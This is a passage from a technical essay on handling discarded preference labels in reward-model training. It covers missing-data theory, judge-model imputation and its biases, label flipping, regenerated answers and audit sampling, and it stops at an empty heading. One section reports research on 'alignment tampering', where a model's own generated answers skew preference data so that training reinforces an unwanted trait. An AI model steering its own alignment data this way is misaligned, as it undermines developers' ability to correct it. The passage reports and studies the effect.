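The formula works only if each round also varies the model's probabilities, because 730 votes don't establish that the split is exactly 60–40. With this variation and many rounds, the standard error in the example is 1.81 points, the same as from the 730 votes alone. The imputed labels have added no information, which is the correct result if the model was trained only on those votes. A model that also uses information from elsewhere could add some, provided that information is accurate for the discards.

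A developer who wants only a reward model, without a measure of its uncertainty, can use the probability itself, 0.6, as a fractional label. The logistic loss is linear in the label, so this gives the same loss as averaging over random draws of the label.

A model that supplies missing labels needs probabilities that match how people's votes divide. Asking a judge model the same question many times and counting its verdicts is an unreliable way to get them, because how much its verdicts vary is a poor guide to whether people would disagree. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of such verdicts with the spread of human ones on 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human votes on pairs of answers. It found no correlation in one setting and a weak correlation in the others.

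Van Buuren tested a related requirement, that an imputer should become less certain when it has less information. He asked GPT-4o mini questions about short passages, ten times each, while gradually removing the passage. On 148 questions that depended strongly on the passage, accuracy fell to 5% once the whole passage was gone, yet the most frequent answer still made up 52% of the answers on average. Entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread, tracked the loss of accuracy much better than the share of the most frequent answer did.

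Neither measure helps when a model is consistently wrong. Without the passage, GPT-4o mini repeated the same wrong answer to 41 of the 400 questions in the full sample. For example, it expanded "AFC" as "Asian Football Confederation" when the passage was about American football. If a judge model had a consistent bias toward long answers, the variance between its imputations would also be close to zero.

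### Replacing the 270 discards

In the original example, the discards are MNAR. The table compares several ways of treating the 270 discards.

| Treatment of the discards | Labels for the longer answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the original labels | 600 of 1,000 | 60.0% |
| Drop them | 570 of 730 | 78.1% |
| Use a judge model that picks the longer answer 90% of the time | 813 of 1,000 | 81.3% |
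| Flip the original labels | 810 of 1,000 | 81.0% |
| Toss a coin for each | 705 of 1,000 | 70.5% |

The judge model and the flips both do worse than dropping the discards. Assigning the missing labels by coin toss does better, because a coin favours the longer answer 50% of the time, which is closer than 78% to the 11% rate among the discarded labels.

The judge model's bias toward longer answers explains only part of its error. If the 270 labels had gone missing at random, the same model would have raised the longer answer's share to 68.1%, an error of 8 points instead of 21. The error is largest when the same bias affects both which labels are missing and how they are replaced. A developer should expect this larger error when using one judge model both to delete labels and to replace them.

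Flipping is correct, however, if the discarded labels were recording errors. Suppose a software bug had swapped the two answers in those 270 records. The 240 people recorded as preferring the shorter answer actually preferred the longer one, and the other 30 preferred the shorter. The true share is then 81.0%, which flipping recovers, and the 60% in the unfiltered data is wrong. We can't tell from the counts whether this happened or every label was accurate.

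Real discards are probably a mixture of correct and wrong labels. Suppose errors are equally common among discarded labels for either answer. In this example, restoring the labels brings the share closest to the truth if fewer than 43% of them are wrong. Dropping them is best between 43% and 93%, and flipping them is best only above 93%. The threshold for flipping is so high because dropping gives nearly the same share as flipping. Other datasets would have different thresholds.

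### Skywork-Reward-V2

The company Skywork AI ran the largest public test of flipping. It gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained eight reward models on a selection of them (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models.

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs. Language models wrote notes on each pair, including how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain. Fewer than 20 annotators then checked labels over about nine months. They could use search engines and chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. Skywork trained a reward model, tested it against the human-checked labels and searched for more pairs like those the model got wrong. Several language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the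 prompt as examples. Skywork ran this cycle eight times.

In the second stage, models handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. If the best reward model from the first stage gave the existing label a probability above 50%, the pair stayed. Otherwise, the language models decided. Skywork also trained a "gold" reward model only on human-checked labels. A pair could pass if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the other reward model. In total, 26 million pairs passed and 14 million did not.

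For an experimental version of its best model, Skywork added pairs from the discard pool with their labels flipped, so that the rejected answer became the chosen one. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, with gains on all seven. The most relevant gain, from 77.3 to 79.8, was on PPE Preference, which contains about 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. The flips therefore brought the model closer to people's choices as well as to machine-made answer keys.

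The extra data volume probably doesn't explain the gain, since adding 12 million unfiltered pairs in an earlier test did not improve on the starting model. The flips also don't seem to have taught the model to reward style. The score rose from 86.5 to 93.5 on the part of RM-Bench that compares a correct answer with a wrong one written in a more impressive style.

### Were the flipped labels wrong?

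Skywork asked people to judge a random sample of the pairs whose labels it had kept or flipped. They agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. When Skywork used either of two older reward models as the filter, people agreed with only 57% or 61% of the flips, so the quality of the filter matters a lot.

If the 86% and 92% held throughout the two pools, the original labels would have matched people's judgments on only about 59% of the 40 million pairs. Such poor labels would explain why adding unfiltered data did nothing. But the team gives no sample size for the 86% and 92%. It says it lacked the budget to assess the relabelled discards rigorously and that they may include noisy or unrepresentative judgments. It also warns that not every discarded pair was wrong or useless. The sample is good evidence that most flips were right, but it doesn't show which kinds of comparison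 account for the other 8%.

Another reason not to apply the result to human feedback in general is that the second-stage flips only replaced one automatic label with another. Skywork had put every pair with an original human label into the first stage, where annotators or language models guided by human examples judged the pairs afresh. Neither case is like flipping people's votes because a judge model disagrees with them.

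Human guidance was also essential. Skywork repeated the first stage with models alone, using an early version of the dataset. The table gives average benchmark scores after the eighth cycle.

| Training data | With human guidance | Models only |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered, with flipped discards added | 83.0 | 74.5 |

The unfiltered data scored 72.2. With human guidance, flipping added 4 points. Without it, flipping made almost no difference at the end and lowered the score in seven of Skywork's nine measurements.

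A more detailed analysis of the first cycle gave similar results. Filtering with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points over plain model labelling.

Most of the benefit, though, came from the notes and tools annotators were given rather than from their unaided choices. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. They raised it to 72.1 when they also had the notes on each pair, and to 74.2 when they could use search engines and chatbots as well. The human-checked labels therefore reflect a written standard and some fact-checking more than spontaneous preference. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this protocol may miss minority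 preferences. Annotators also discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which answer was better, so the reference labels have gaps too, probably among close comparisons.

Without human examples, language models matched the human-checked labels on 75% of objective comparisons but only 63% of subjective ones. With human guidance and similar examples in the prompt, they matched 93% and 84%. A filter that removes disagreements discards a larger share of subjective comparisons than objective ones, so a judge model's overall accuracy probably overstates how well it would label the discarded comparisons.

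### Evidence from surveys

Benchmarks show whether replacement labels make a better reward model, but not whether the labels are good imputations. Holtdirk and colleagues tested imputation on survey answers. They took 140 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, on topics such as guns, privacy and inequality. For each question, they sampled 500 people whose answers they knew, deleted half of the answers, and had language models and statistical methods fill them in.

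They deleted answers in five ways. One was completely at random (MCAR). In two others, the chance of deletion depended on the person's political ideology, which stayed in the data (MAR). More conservative people were more likely to lose their answers in one, and more liberal people in the other. In the last two, the chance depended on the deleted answer itself (MNAR), again with one in each direction.

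The researchers gave the language models each person's demographic details and, in the best set-up, the answers of 100 similar people. The models assigned a probability to each possible answer. The researchers drew five imputations from those probabilities, estimated how strongly the opinion was related to ideology, and compared the estimate with the value from the full data. Coverage is how often the 95% confidence interval contained the full-data value, so it should be close to 95%.

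| Method | Error, MAR | Coverage, MAR | Error, MNAR | Coverage, MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete records | 0.046 | 91.4% | 0.062 | 88.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 0.064 | 65.1% | 0.049 | 77.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 0.044 | 88.2% | 0.048 | 87.5% |
| MICE with predictive mean matching | 0.047 | 95.4% | 0.052 | 88.4% |
| TabPFN | 0.041 | 88.6% | 0.047 | 86.1% |

MICE is a standard statistical program that here fills each gap with a real answer from a similar person, and TabPFN is a model pretrained on tables of data. The best language model was about as accurate as either. It was no better under MNAR, where outside knowledge might be expected to help most. None of the methods reached 95% coverage under MNAR. The language model took about 15 minutes per run on specialised hardware, while the statistical methods took a few seconds.

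The language model's coverage depended more on the subject than MICE's did. It fell to 76% in the worst of the 14 surveys, while MICE's never fell below 86%. The lowest figures came from surveys on race and on gender and leadership. If the same holds for judge models, replacement labels will be least reliable on the contested topics where annotators disagree and filters delete the most data.

Predictive accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of an imputation. A version of MICE based on decision trees was the best or nearly the best at matching the deleted answers, but its coverage was only 73% to 85%. Across ten methods, the ranking by this kind of accuracy closely matched the ranking by error under MAR, with a correlation of 0.83, but the correlation fell to 0.01 under MNAR. A method scores well on accuracy by guessing the most likely answer, and under MNAR the answers it learns from are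 a skewed sample.

Survey questions resemble comparisons in some ways. In both, people choose from a short list, often with no correct answer, and responses go missing for reasons related to the responses themselves. But the survey data included twelve facts about each person, while a preference dataset often has none. Statistical methods can use a survey's fixed columns, but every comparison involves new text, which a language model can read and MICE can't. Many comparisons also depend on facts, and a model with a search engine may judge those better than a hurried annotator.

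The missing value also plays a different role in the analysis. In the surveys, the missing answer was used to predict ideology, and a linear regression stays unbiased when the chance of being missing depends only on the predictor. In a reward model, the missing label is the outcome, so the surveys' error figures don't carry over to preference data. The warning about accuracy still applies, because it follows from what accuracy measures.

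### Agreement with people is not enough

Developers tend to justify judge models by how often they agree with people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85% of the human labels, excluding ties. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51, and no other judge model scored higher.

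Agreement also depends on whom the developer hired. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined comparisons in MultiPref on which most experts preferred one outcome and most crowd workers preferred another. Three judge models matched the crowd on 40% to 46% of these comparisons, the experts on 33% to 34%, and neither on the rest. If a filter had removed the experts' votes, these models would often have replaced them with the crowd's preference.

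*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a more careful approach. At least three people and a model label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. If the model does well enough against at least half of the people, the test justifies using it in their place. At least one model passed on nine of ten datasets.

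To justify replacement labels, the developer would have to draw the test items from the discards. Even then, a model can score well on the standard version of the test by always choosing the popular answer. If 60% of people prefer the longer answer, a model that always picks it agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree with each other only 52% of the time, because either may be in the minority. The model would therefore look better than a human annotator, even though its labels would leave the minority's preference out of the data. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for subjective tasks that accounts for minority opinions.

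The votes that led to a discard can't be used to test the model's labels either. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that choosing items because raters disagreed lowers the measured agreement between those raters. A judge model can then seem to agree with people better than they agree with one another, and the same comparison can also overstate another human's agreement with them. A fair test needs new votes on the discarded items, and a developer who has those can also use them to correct the model's labels.

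### When a judge model's bias matches the reason for the discard

Judge models have several known biases. How much each one distorts replacement labels depends on whether it is related to what the filter removed.

Researchers disagree about whether models favor longer answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, including jargon, vagueness and flattery, the models' choices conflicted with the majority vote of three people in 39.4% of cases. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and the verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judge models.

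Newer models can't fully explain the difference, since both studies included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference in method probably matters more. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs, in which length and quality vary together, so an overall correlation near zero doesn't rule out a bias toward padding when the content is the same. Their result does suggest that length now has little influence on most verdicts.

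The judge model in the worked example, which picks the longer answer 90% of the time, is therefore extreme. A judge that did so 60% of the time would bring the longer answer's share to 73.2%, which is still far from the true 60% but closer than the 78.1% that results from dropping the discards.

Position affects some models more than others. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B favoured one of them by 69 to 31. Two judge models had a marked position bias but gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again, so repeating a question doesn't reveal the bias, but swapping the answers does. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that the swap changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge model.

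According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. Close pairs are also the ones that people call ties and developers drop. If the answers are in random order, a judge model that chooses by position labels these pairs almost at random. This pulls their estimated reward gap towards zero, which is harmless for true ties. But if one system's answers always come second, the bias becomes a preference for or against that system.

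Developers can ask the judge model to compare each pair in both orders, but they must then decide how to handle conflicting verdicts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found conflicts in 55.4% of pairs for a panel of four older open models and counted them as ties. Counting them as ties cancels the effect of position but also loses any real preference in those pairs. A developer who drops the pairs instead creates a second set of missing labels, again concentrated among close comparisons.

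Awuni and colleagues mainly studied whether judge models favour answers from their own family of models. They compared how different judge models treated the same family's answers, and all four favoured their own family, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). The effect remained when they controlled for human judgments of quality. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found family bias in GPT and Claude judge models, but none in Llama or Mistral.

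The average advantage of 6.7 points applies only to the replaced labels, so its effect on the whole dataset is smaller. If a judge model replaces 27% of the labels and is otherwise accurate, its family's answers gain about 1.8 points overall. The damage is greater if the same model also chose which labels to discard. It would have deleted mostly votes for other families' answers, and its replacements would turn many of them into votes for its own family's.

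## What changes when the answers themselves are regenerated?

A replacement label leaves the prompt and both answers unchanged. Some developers instead have a model write new answers and train on the new pair in place of the discarded comparison. This restores the dataset to its original size, but it doesn't fill in the missing preference, because nobody has said which of the two original answers is better.

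### A new pair asks a different question

In the 1,000-comparison example, suppose the developer replaces each of the 270 discards with a new pair. The shorter answer stays, and a model writes a better longer one, which 95% of people prefer. People label the new pairs without mistakes. About 257 of these labels favour the longer answer, which brings its share of the dataset to 82.7%. Dropping the discards gives 78.1%, which is closer to the original 60%. Every label is correct, but 270 of them are about a better answer than the one people originally judged. A reward model that detects the improvement can attribute the extra wins to it, but otherwise it will attribute them to length.

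Comparisons with new answers can recover the old preference only indirectly. Under Bradley–Terry, the score gap between the original answers A and B equals the A–C gap minus the B–C gap, where C is a new answer. Estimating both gaps takes two human-labelled comparisons, so it is cheaper to ask people to compare A and B again.

Changing the prompt can reverse the preference. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied answers that broke one of a prompt's rules but were otherwise good, such as a list of three bullet points when the user had asked for two. Their pipeline had the model correct its answer, then trained it to prefer the corrected version. For 282 of the failed answers, a second model also wrote a new prompt that the answer did satisfy. In a blind check of 200 similar cases, the majority of three annotators preferred the failed answer under its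 new prompt 99% of the time.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on the original prompts, where the corrected answer always won, ranked the failed answer higher under its new prompt in just 6.8% of 146 test cases. Adding the 282 pairs with new prompts raised the figure to 62.3%, whereas adding 282 copies of existing pairs made no difference. The first model had apparently learned that the failed answers were bad in general, when they were bad only for the original prompts.

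### Generating until an answer passes

Many pipelines generate answers until one passes a check. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the generator writes answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$, the check accepts it with probability $a(y)$, and the attempts are independent. The chance that a single attempt passes is $A = \sum_y q(y)\,a(y)$. For $y$ to be the accepted answer on attempt $k$, the first $k-1$ attempts must fail, and the next must produce $y$ and pass. Adding up these chances gives

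$$P(\text{accepted answer} = y) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-A)^{k-1}\, q(y)\,a(y) = \frac{q(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y')\,a(y')}.$$

Suppose the generator writes in two styles equally often, and the check accepts 80% of answers in the first style and 20% in the second. Half of all attempts pass, so an accepted answer takes two attempts on average. The first style makes up 80% of the accepted answers and the second 20%. Allowing more attempts doesn't restore the second style's share, because the same check applies to each new attempt.

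The imbalance is larger if the check also supplies the labels. If a developer pairs accepted answers with rejected ones, 80% of the accepted answers are in the first style and 80% of the rejected answers are in the second. The first style therefore wins in 64% of pairs and loses in 4%, while the other 32% contain two answers in the same style. In pairs with both styles, the first wins 94% of the time.

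Retrying also affects which prompts remain. If no answer to a prompt can pass, the prompt disappears from the data. If the developer allows $K$ attempts, a prompt remains with probability $1-(1-A)^K$. With one attempt, an easy prompt with $A = 0.5$ is ten times as likely to remain as a hard one with $A = 0.05$. With ten attempts, the chances are 99.9% and 40%, so retrying restores much of the original mix of prompts but not all of it.

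Real pipelines often tell the generator what was wrong with its last attempt, which changes $q$ from one attempt to the next. *CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps with synthetic records rather than preference pairs. A language model turned lists of medical facts into text, and a checker checked whether all the facts were there. On the first attempt, Llama 3.1 70B passed with 82% of typical records but only 18% of unusual ones, because it tended to replace unlikely facts with likelier ones. After up to ten attempts with feedback, the pass rates were 99% and 88%, and the overall failure rate had fallen from 34% to 4%. An 8-billion-parameter model still failed on 42% of the unusual records.

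Cheng and colleagues recommend logging every failure so that users of the data can give more weight to the kinds of record that rarely pass, but weighting cannot restore a kind that never passes. In Wang and colleagues' pipeline, 2,428 answers met at least half of their prompt's rules but not all of them. The model rewrote these answers with hints from a stronger model, and 1,443 of the rewrites met every rule. The other 985 answers had no usable correction, so the training data underrepresents whichever rules are hardest for the model.

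Some developers remove the hardest prompts on purpose. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), about a model that handles text and images, describes a filter for science and mathematics questions. It drops a question if the model answers it correctly in none of 16 attempts, or in more than 75% of them. If every attempt fails, the answer key may be wrong. But a model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so the filter also removes questions the model could have learned from. ByteDance used the remaining questions for training with automatically checked answers, not for preference comparisons. It separately dropped preference prompts if the best answer's reward was close to the average, which probably removed many prompts where people would also see little difference between the answers.

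### Corrected and corrupted answers

Meta's 2024 report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, describes several kinds of regenerated answer. For each prompt from its annotation project, Meta sampled 10 to 30 answers and kept the one with the highest reward as an example for the model to imitate. Annotators could also edit their chosen answer to improve it, which produced a ranking of three answers with the edited one first. For questions about images, Meta had a language model insert subtle errors into good answers, such as a wrong object or a mistake in a calculation, and used the original as the chosen answer and the corrupted version as the rejected one.

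In the corrupted pairs, the label follows from how the developer made the pair, so nobody has to compare the answers. The labels are therefore easy to produce and mostly correct, but the way a pair was made can also reveal the label. ByteDance's report warns that training on deliberate errors often generalises poorly, because the reward model learns to recognise the pattern of the edits. It cites earlier studies for this and reports no test of its own. ByteDance instead sampled several answers to questions with known solutions. It ranked correct, well-formatted answers first, wrong but well-formatted answers second, and wrong, badly formatted answers last.

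Another way to reduce such clues is to control both answers. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for pairs used to test models rather than train them. Gemini 3 Pro wrote an answer that met a full list of criteria, then a worse answer of about the same length that broke only one to five of them. GPT-4.1 checked each answer and sent it back with comments until it met or broke the criteria as intended. In a sample of 100 pairs, human reviewers agreed with the pipeline's labels 92% of the time. Matching the lengths removes one clue, but the worse answers still contain mistakes made on request, which may differ from those a model makes when asked for a good answer.

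In *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model in training writes five answers, and a judge model with access to tools such as web search picks the best and the worst. A reward model then scores the pair. If the score is too low, the system rewrites the instructions to both the generator and the judge and starts again. The published algorithm sets no limit on the number of attempts. For text, GPT-4o was both the judge and the reward model, so the final check was not independent of the labels.

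The medical-image version of the system took the chosen answers from a reference dataset, because the model's own answers weren't good enough, and only the rejected ones from the model. A model trained on such pairs could learn to tell reference text from its own without learning any medicine, the same risk as with corrupted answers.

### Traits that travel with good answers

A check can favour a style without anyone intending it. In the two-style example, the 80% and 20% acceptance rates could come from a check that doesn't depend on style, if answers in the first style are better more often. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies this problem in models that write the answers used to align them. It uses its title term for cases in which a model's own answers skew the preference data so that training reinforces an unwanted trait. This can happen without intent,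 although the term suggests otherwise.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to write two kinds of answer to prompts containing "can you". One kind was accurate and safe and kept mentioning "AI". The other was unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

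In 41.21% of the pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. When 20 people chose the best and worst answers to about 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. Given two otherwise similar answers, the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it wasn't biased towards the word. But a reward model trained on the pairs scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such cases. Training the language model on these preferences, with either reinforcement learning or DPO, raised the share of its answers that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100%.

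The rise to 100% depends on a model that the researchers built to have this flaw, and on bad answers that were extremely bad. The variations on the experiment are more relevant to regenerated pairs. When the two kinds of answer differed only slightly in quality, picking the best of 16 still raised the share with the keyword from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they barely differed, the share did not rise. Four outside reward models that preferred answers without the keyword still made it more common, because they chose the better answers. An unbiased check is therefore not enough to keep a trait from spreading.

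In another variation, the model wrote answers with and without the keyword regardless of the prompt. The table compares the results with what would happen if an answer with the keyword always beat one without it. In that case, the best of $N$ answers would lack the keyword only if all $N$ did.

| Answers sampled per prompt | Observed share with "AI" | Share if "AI" always won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
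| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 99.99% |

A developer who replaces only some comparisons may still see the effect. Hahm and colleagues mixed Anthropic's public comparisons with pairs in which only the chosen answer had the keyword, and the effect appeared once these pairs made up 5% of the data. A reward model trained on the skewed pairs can also pass the trait to other models. When the researchers used one to train two ordinary models, the share of answers with "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

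As the researchers say, it is an open question whether this happens in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues report a possible natural example. When they trained their model only on pairs in which a corrected answer beat a failed one, its average answer length on one benchmark grew from 1,584 tokens (word fragments) to 5,920. When they added the 282 new-prompt pairs, the average was 2,565. They suggest that the model wrote more to satisfy more rules, but they didn't test this.

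A developer can look for a known trait by counting how often it appears in only the chosen answer and how often in only the rejected one, then comparing those counts with the same counts in human-labelled data. Unknown traits are harder to find. Hahm and colleagues' automatic detector, which looks for two distinct clusters of answers with different rewards, has a false positive rate of 56%.

The researchers also tried repeated regeneration, collecting new pairs from the trained model and retraining the reward model over five rounds. By the fifth round, most new pairs had the keyword in both answers, so those pairs did not train the reward model to favour it. The trait spread much less in that round, but answer quality also improved more slowly.

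### Why developers regenerate answers anyway

New answers help mainly because they resemble what the current model writes. DPO adjusts the probabilities of the particular answers in its data, so old pairs may correct mistakes that the model no longer makes. Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, using all its available preference data for the reward model but only the latest batches for DPO. It reported that these batches matched the current model better. Similarly, Wang and colleagues had the stronger model give hints instead of answers so that the corrections would be in the trained model's own words.

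This limits what recovering an old label can achieve. A human preference between two answers from an outdated model is still good evidence for a reward model, which has to score text regardless of its source. The same preference is less useful for DPO, even if the label is perfect.

Regeneration also keeps prompts that a strict filter would discard. Meta, for example, revised the hardest coding answers, which reversed a fall in benchmark scores. In a separate set of about a million synthetic coding dialogues, around 20% of solutions were wrong at first but correct after the model revised them using the error messages. Discarding these would probably have removed many of the harder solutions.

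Zhou and colleagues tested how much the feedback loop adds. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Task | Judge model alone | With tools | With tools and feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 56.9 | 59.9 | 61.0 |
| Everyday images | 67.9 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Medical images | 23.4 | 25.2 | 30.6 |
| Robot control | 28.0 | 30.5 | 40.5 |

The loop helped on every task, and helped most where the starting model was weakest. But it rewrites the judge's instructions as well as the generator's, so the gains may come partly from better labels. The text score is an average over mathematics and science questions with known answers, so it measures accuracy rather than preference.

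Developers who keep their discarded comparisons can link each one to the pair that replaced it. If they also recorded the number of attempts for each prompt, they could see which prompts nearly dropped out of the dataset.

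## Can the retained data show whether the discards were random?

The retained data generally can't show whether the discards were random, because many different sets of discards could have left the same data. Someone who has only the retained comparisons must therefore make an assumption about the rest.

In the 1,000-comparison example, someone who downloads the dataset has 730 labels, 570 of them for the longer answer, and a note that the other 270 failed a quality check. At least two histories fit these facts.

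| | Filter favours longer answers | Filter ignores the label |
|---|---|---|
| Discards that prefer the longer answer | 30 of 270 | about 211 of 270 |
| Retention rate, longer answer preferred | 95% | 73% |
| Retention rate, shorter answer preferred | 40% | 73% |
| Retained labels | 570 and 160 | 570 and 160 |
| True share for the longer answer | 60.0% | 78.1% |
| Type of missingness | MNAR | MCAR |

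A reward model trained on the 730 labels would be identical in both worlds, and any test of how well it fits those labels would give the same result. Collecting more data through the same filter would not help either.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, write the problem as an equation. Let $\pi_1$ be the retention rate for labels that favour the longer answer and $\pi_0$ the rate for the others. Dividing the retained labels of each kind by their retention rate gives the original number, and the two original shares must add up to 1:

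$$\frac{0.57}{\pi_1} + \frac{0.16}{\pi_0} = 1.$$

The data give both numerators but neither retention rate, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. Retention rates of 95% and 40% satisfy it, and so does a rate of 73% for both.

### A MAR counterpart for every MNAR model

The problem remains with more complicated data. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any MNAR model an analyst fits, some MAR model fits the observed data exactly as well.

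Molenberghs and colleagues split the fitted MNAR model into three parts: how often values are missing, how the observed values are distributed in complete and incomplete records, and how the missing values are distributed given the observed ones. The last part comes entirely from the model's assumptions, because the missing values were never observed. They replace it with the distribution that MAR requires. For preference labels, this gives the discards of each type the same split as the retained comparisons of that type. The fit doesn't change, because the likelihood of the observed data sums over all possible missing values, and their probabilities add up to 1 before and after the replacement.

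Suppose an analyst fits a model with retention rates of 95% and 40%, which implies that 30 discards favour the longer answer. The MAR counterpart assigns $270 \times 570/730$, or about 211, of them to the longer answer. The two models differ only in how they assign about 181 discarded labels, which the analyst can't see.

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the result with a survey of 2,074 Slovenians, conducted a month before a vote on independence from Yugoslavia. Many people answered "don't know" when asked whether they favoured independence or would vote. Staying at home counted as a "no", so the researchers wanted the share of people who would turn out and vote "yes". Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four models fit the observed answers perfectly but gave different predictions for the missing ones. All four have the same MAR counterpart, which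 gives 89.2%. In the vote itself, the share was 88.5%.

The researchers conclude that MAR is a sensible choice for the main analysis. It worked well here, but they could confirm that only because the vote took place. Undecided voters are also a poor comparison for labels that a filter deletes because a judge model disagrees with them.

### What a test can refute

An analyst who has the prompts and answers from the discarded comparisons can test whether the discards are MCAR. If retention rates differ between types of comparison by more than chance would explain, the discards are not MCAR. The usual methods are a table of retention rates or a logistic regression that predicts retention from recorded features. Someone who downloads the dataset can't run this test if the developer deleted whole rows.

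Suppose that half of the 1,000 comparisons are about programming and half about cooking. The filter retains 420 of the programming comparisons (84%) and 310 of the cooking ones (62%). With 500 comparisons in each group, chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 22 points, so the discards are not MCAR. But the gap could have arisen in two ways:

- The filter may look only at the topic. The discards are then MAR, and the retained shares within each topic are correct: 90.5% for programming and 61.3% for cooking. After weighting the topics equally, the longer answer's overall share is 75.9%.
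- The filter may look only at the label and retain 95% of those for the longer answer and 40% of the others. If 80% of people prefer the longer answer on programming and 40% on cooking, exactly the same comparisons remain, but the overall share is 60%.

A test that finds no difference proves even less. In the original example, all comparisons are of the same type, so retention can't vary with any recorded feature, even though the filter strongly favours one answer.

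Some analysts test MAR against a particular MNAR model. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that the result holds only if that MNAR model is correct, which nobody can verify from the observed data. Fitted selection models, the subject of the next section, all rely on such assumptions.

### Audit samples

The original labels are the most useful outside information. A developer who kept them can count 30 for the longer answer and 240 for the shorter one, which shows whether the discards were random without any statistics. If the labels are gone or never existed, someone has to collect new ones from people.

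It is enough to ask about a random sample of the discards. *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* (Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that Hansen and Hurwitz proposed in 1946 for postal surveys. Interviewers visited a random sample of the people who had not replied, and each interview was weighted by the number of non-respondents it represented.

Suppose a developer draws 60 of the 270 discards at random and has people judge them again, and 7 prefer the longer answer. Each audited label stands for 4.5 discards, so the estimated share is

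$$\frac{570 + 4.5 \times 7}{1000} \approx 60.2\%.$$

The share among the discards is 11.7%, with a standard error of about 3.7 points after adjusting for the audit's coverage of 60 of the 270 labels. Since discards make up 27% of the dataset, the standard error of the overall share is only about 1 point, and its 95% interval is roughly 58% to 62%.

This interval describes the 1,000 comparisons. The 1,000 people are a sample from a wider population, so the interval for that population would run from about 57% to 64%.

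The audit also tests whether the discards resemble the retained labels. If they did, about 47 of the 60 audited labels would favour the longer answer instead of 7. Ten audited labels would be enough to distinguish the two worlds in the table about 99% of the time. Estimating the preference for each type of comparison takes far more labels. With 50 topics, for example, 60 labels would provide about one per topic, which is too few to correct a reward model for each one.

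Survey researchers have run such follow-ups at scale. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a postal survey in two states. About 53,000 people responded, at rates of 27% in one state and 39% in the other. The researchers then sampled 1,300 people who had not replied. With payments and a shorter questionnaire, more than 90% of them responded.

Researchers have also tested whether preference ratings are missing at random. In 2006, users of Yahoo's internet radio service rated ten songs chosen at random. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compared these ratings with the ones that 5,400 of the users had already chosen to give. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. When asked, 65% of users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

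Marlin and colleagues call this compelling but not conclusive evidence against MAR. Users could influence which songs the service played, so some of the difference may come from which songs they heard rather than which they chose to rate. An audit of discarded comparisons avoids this problem if it uses the same prompts and answers.

### What can spoil an audit

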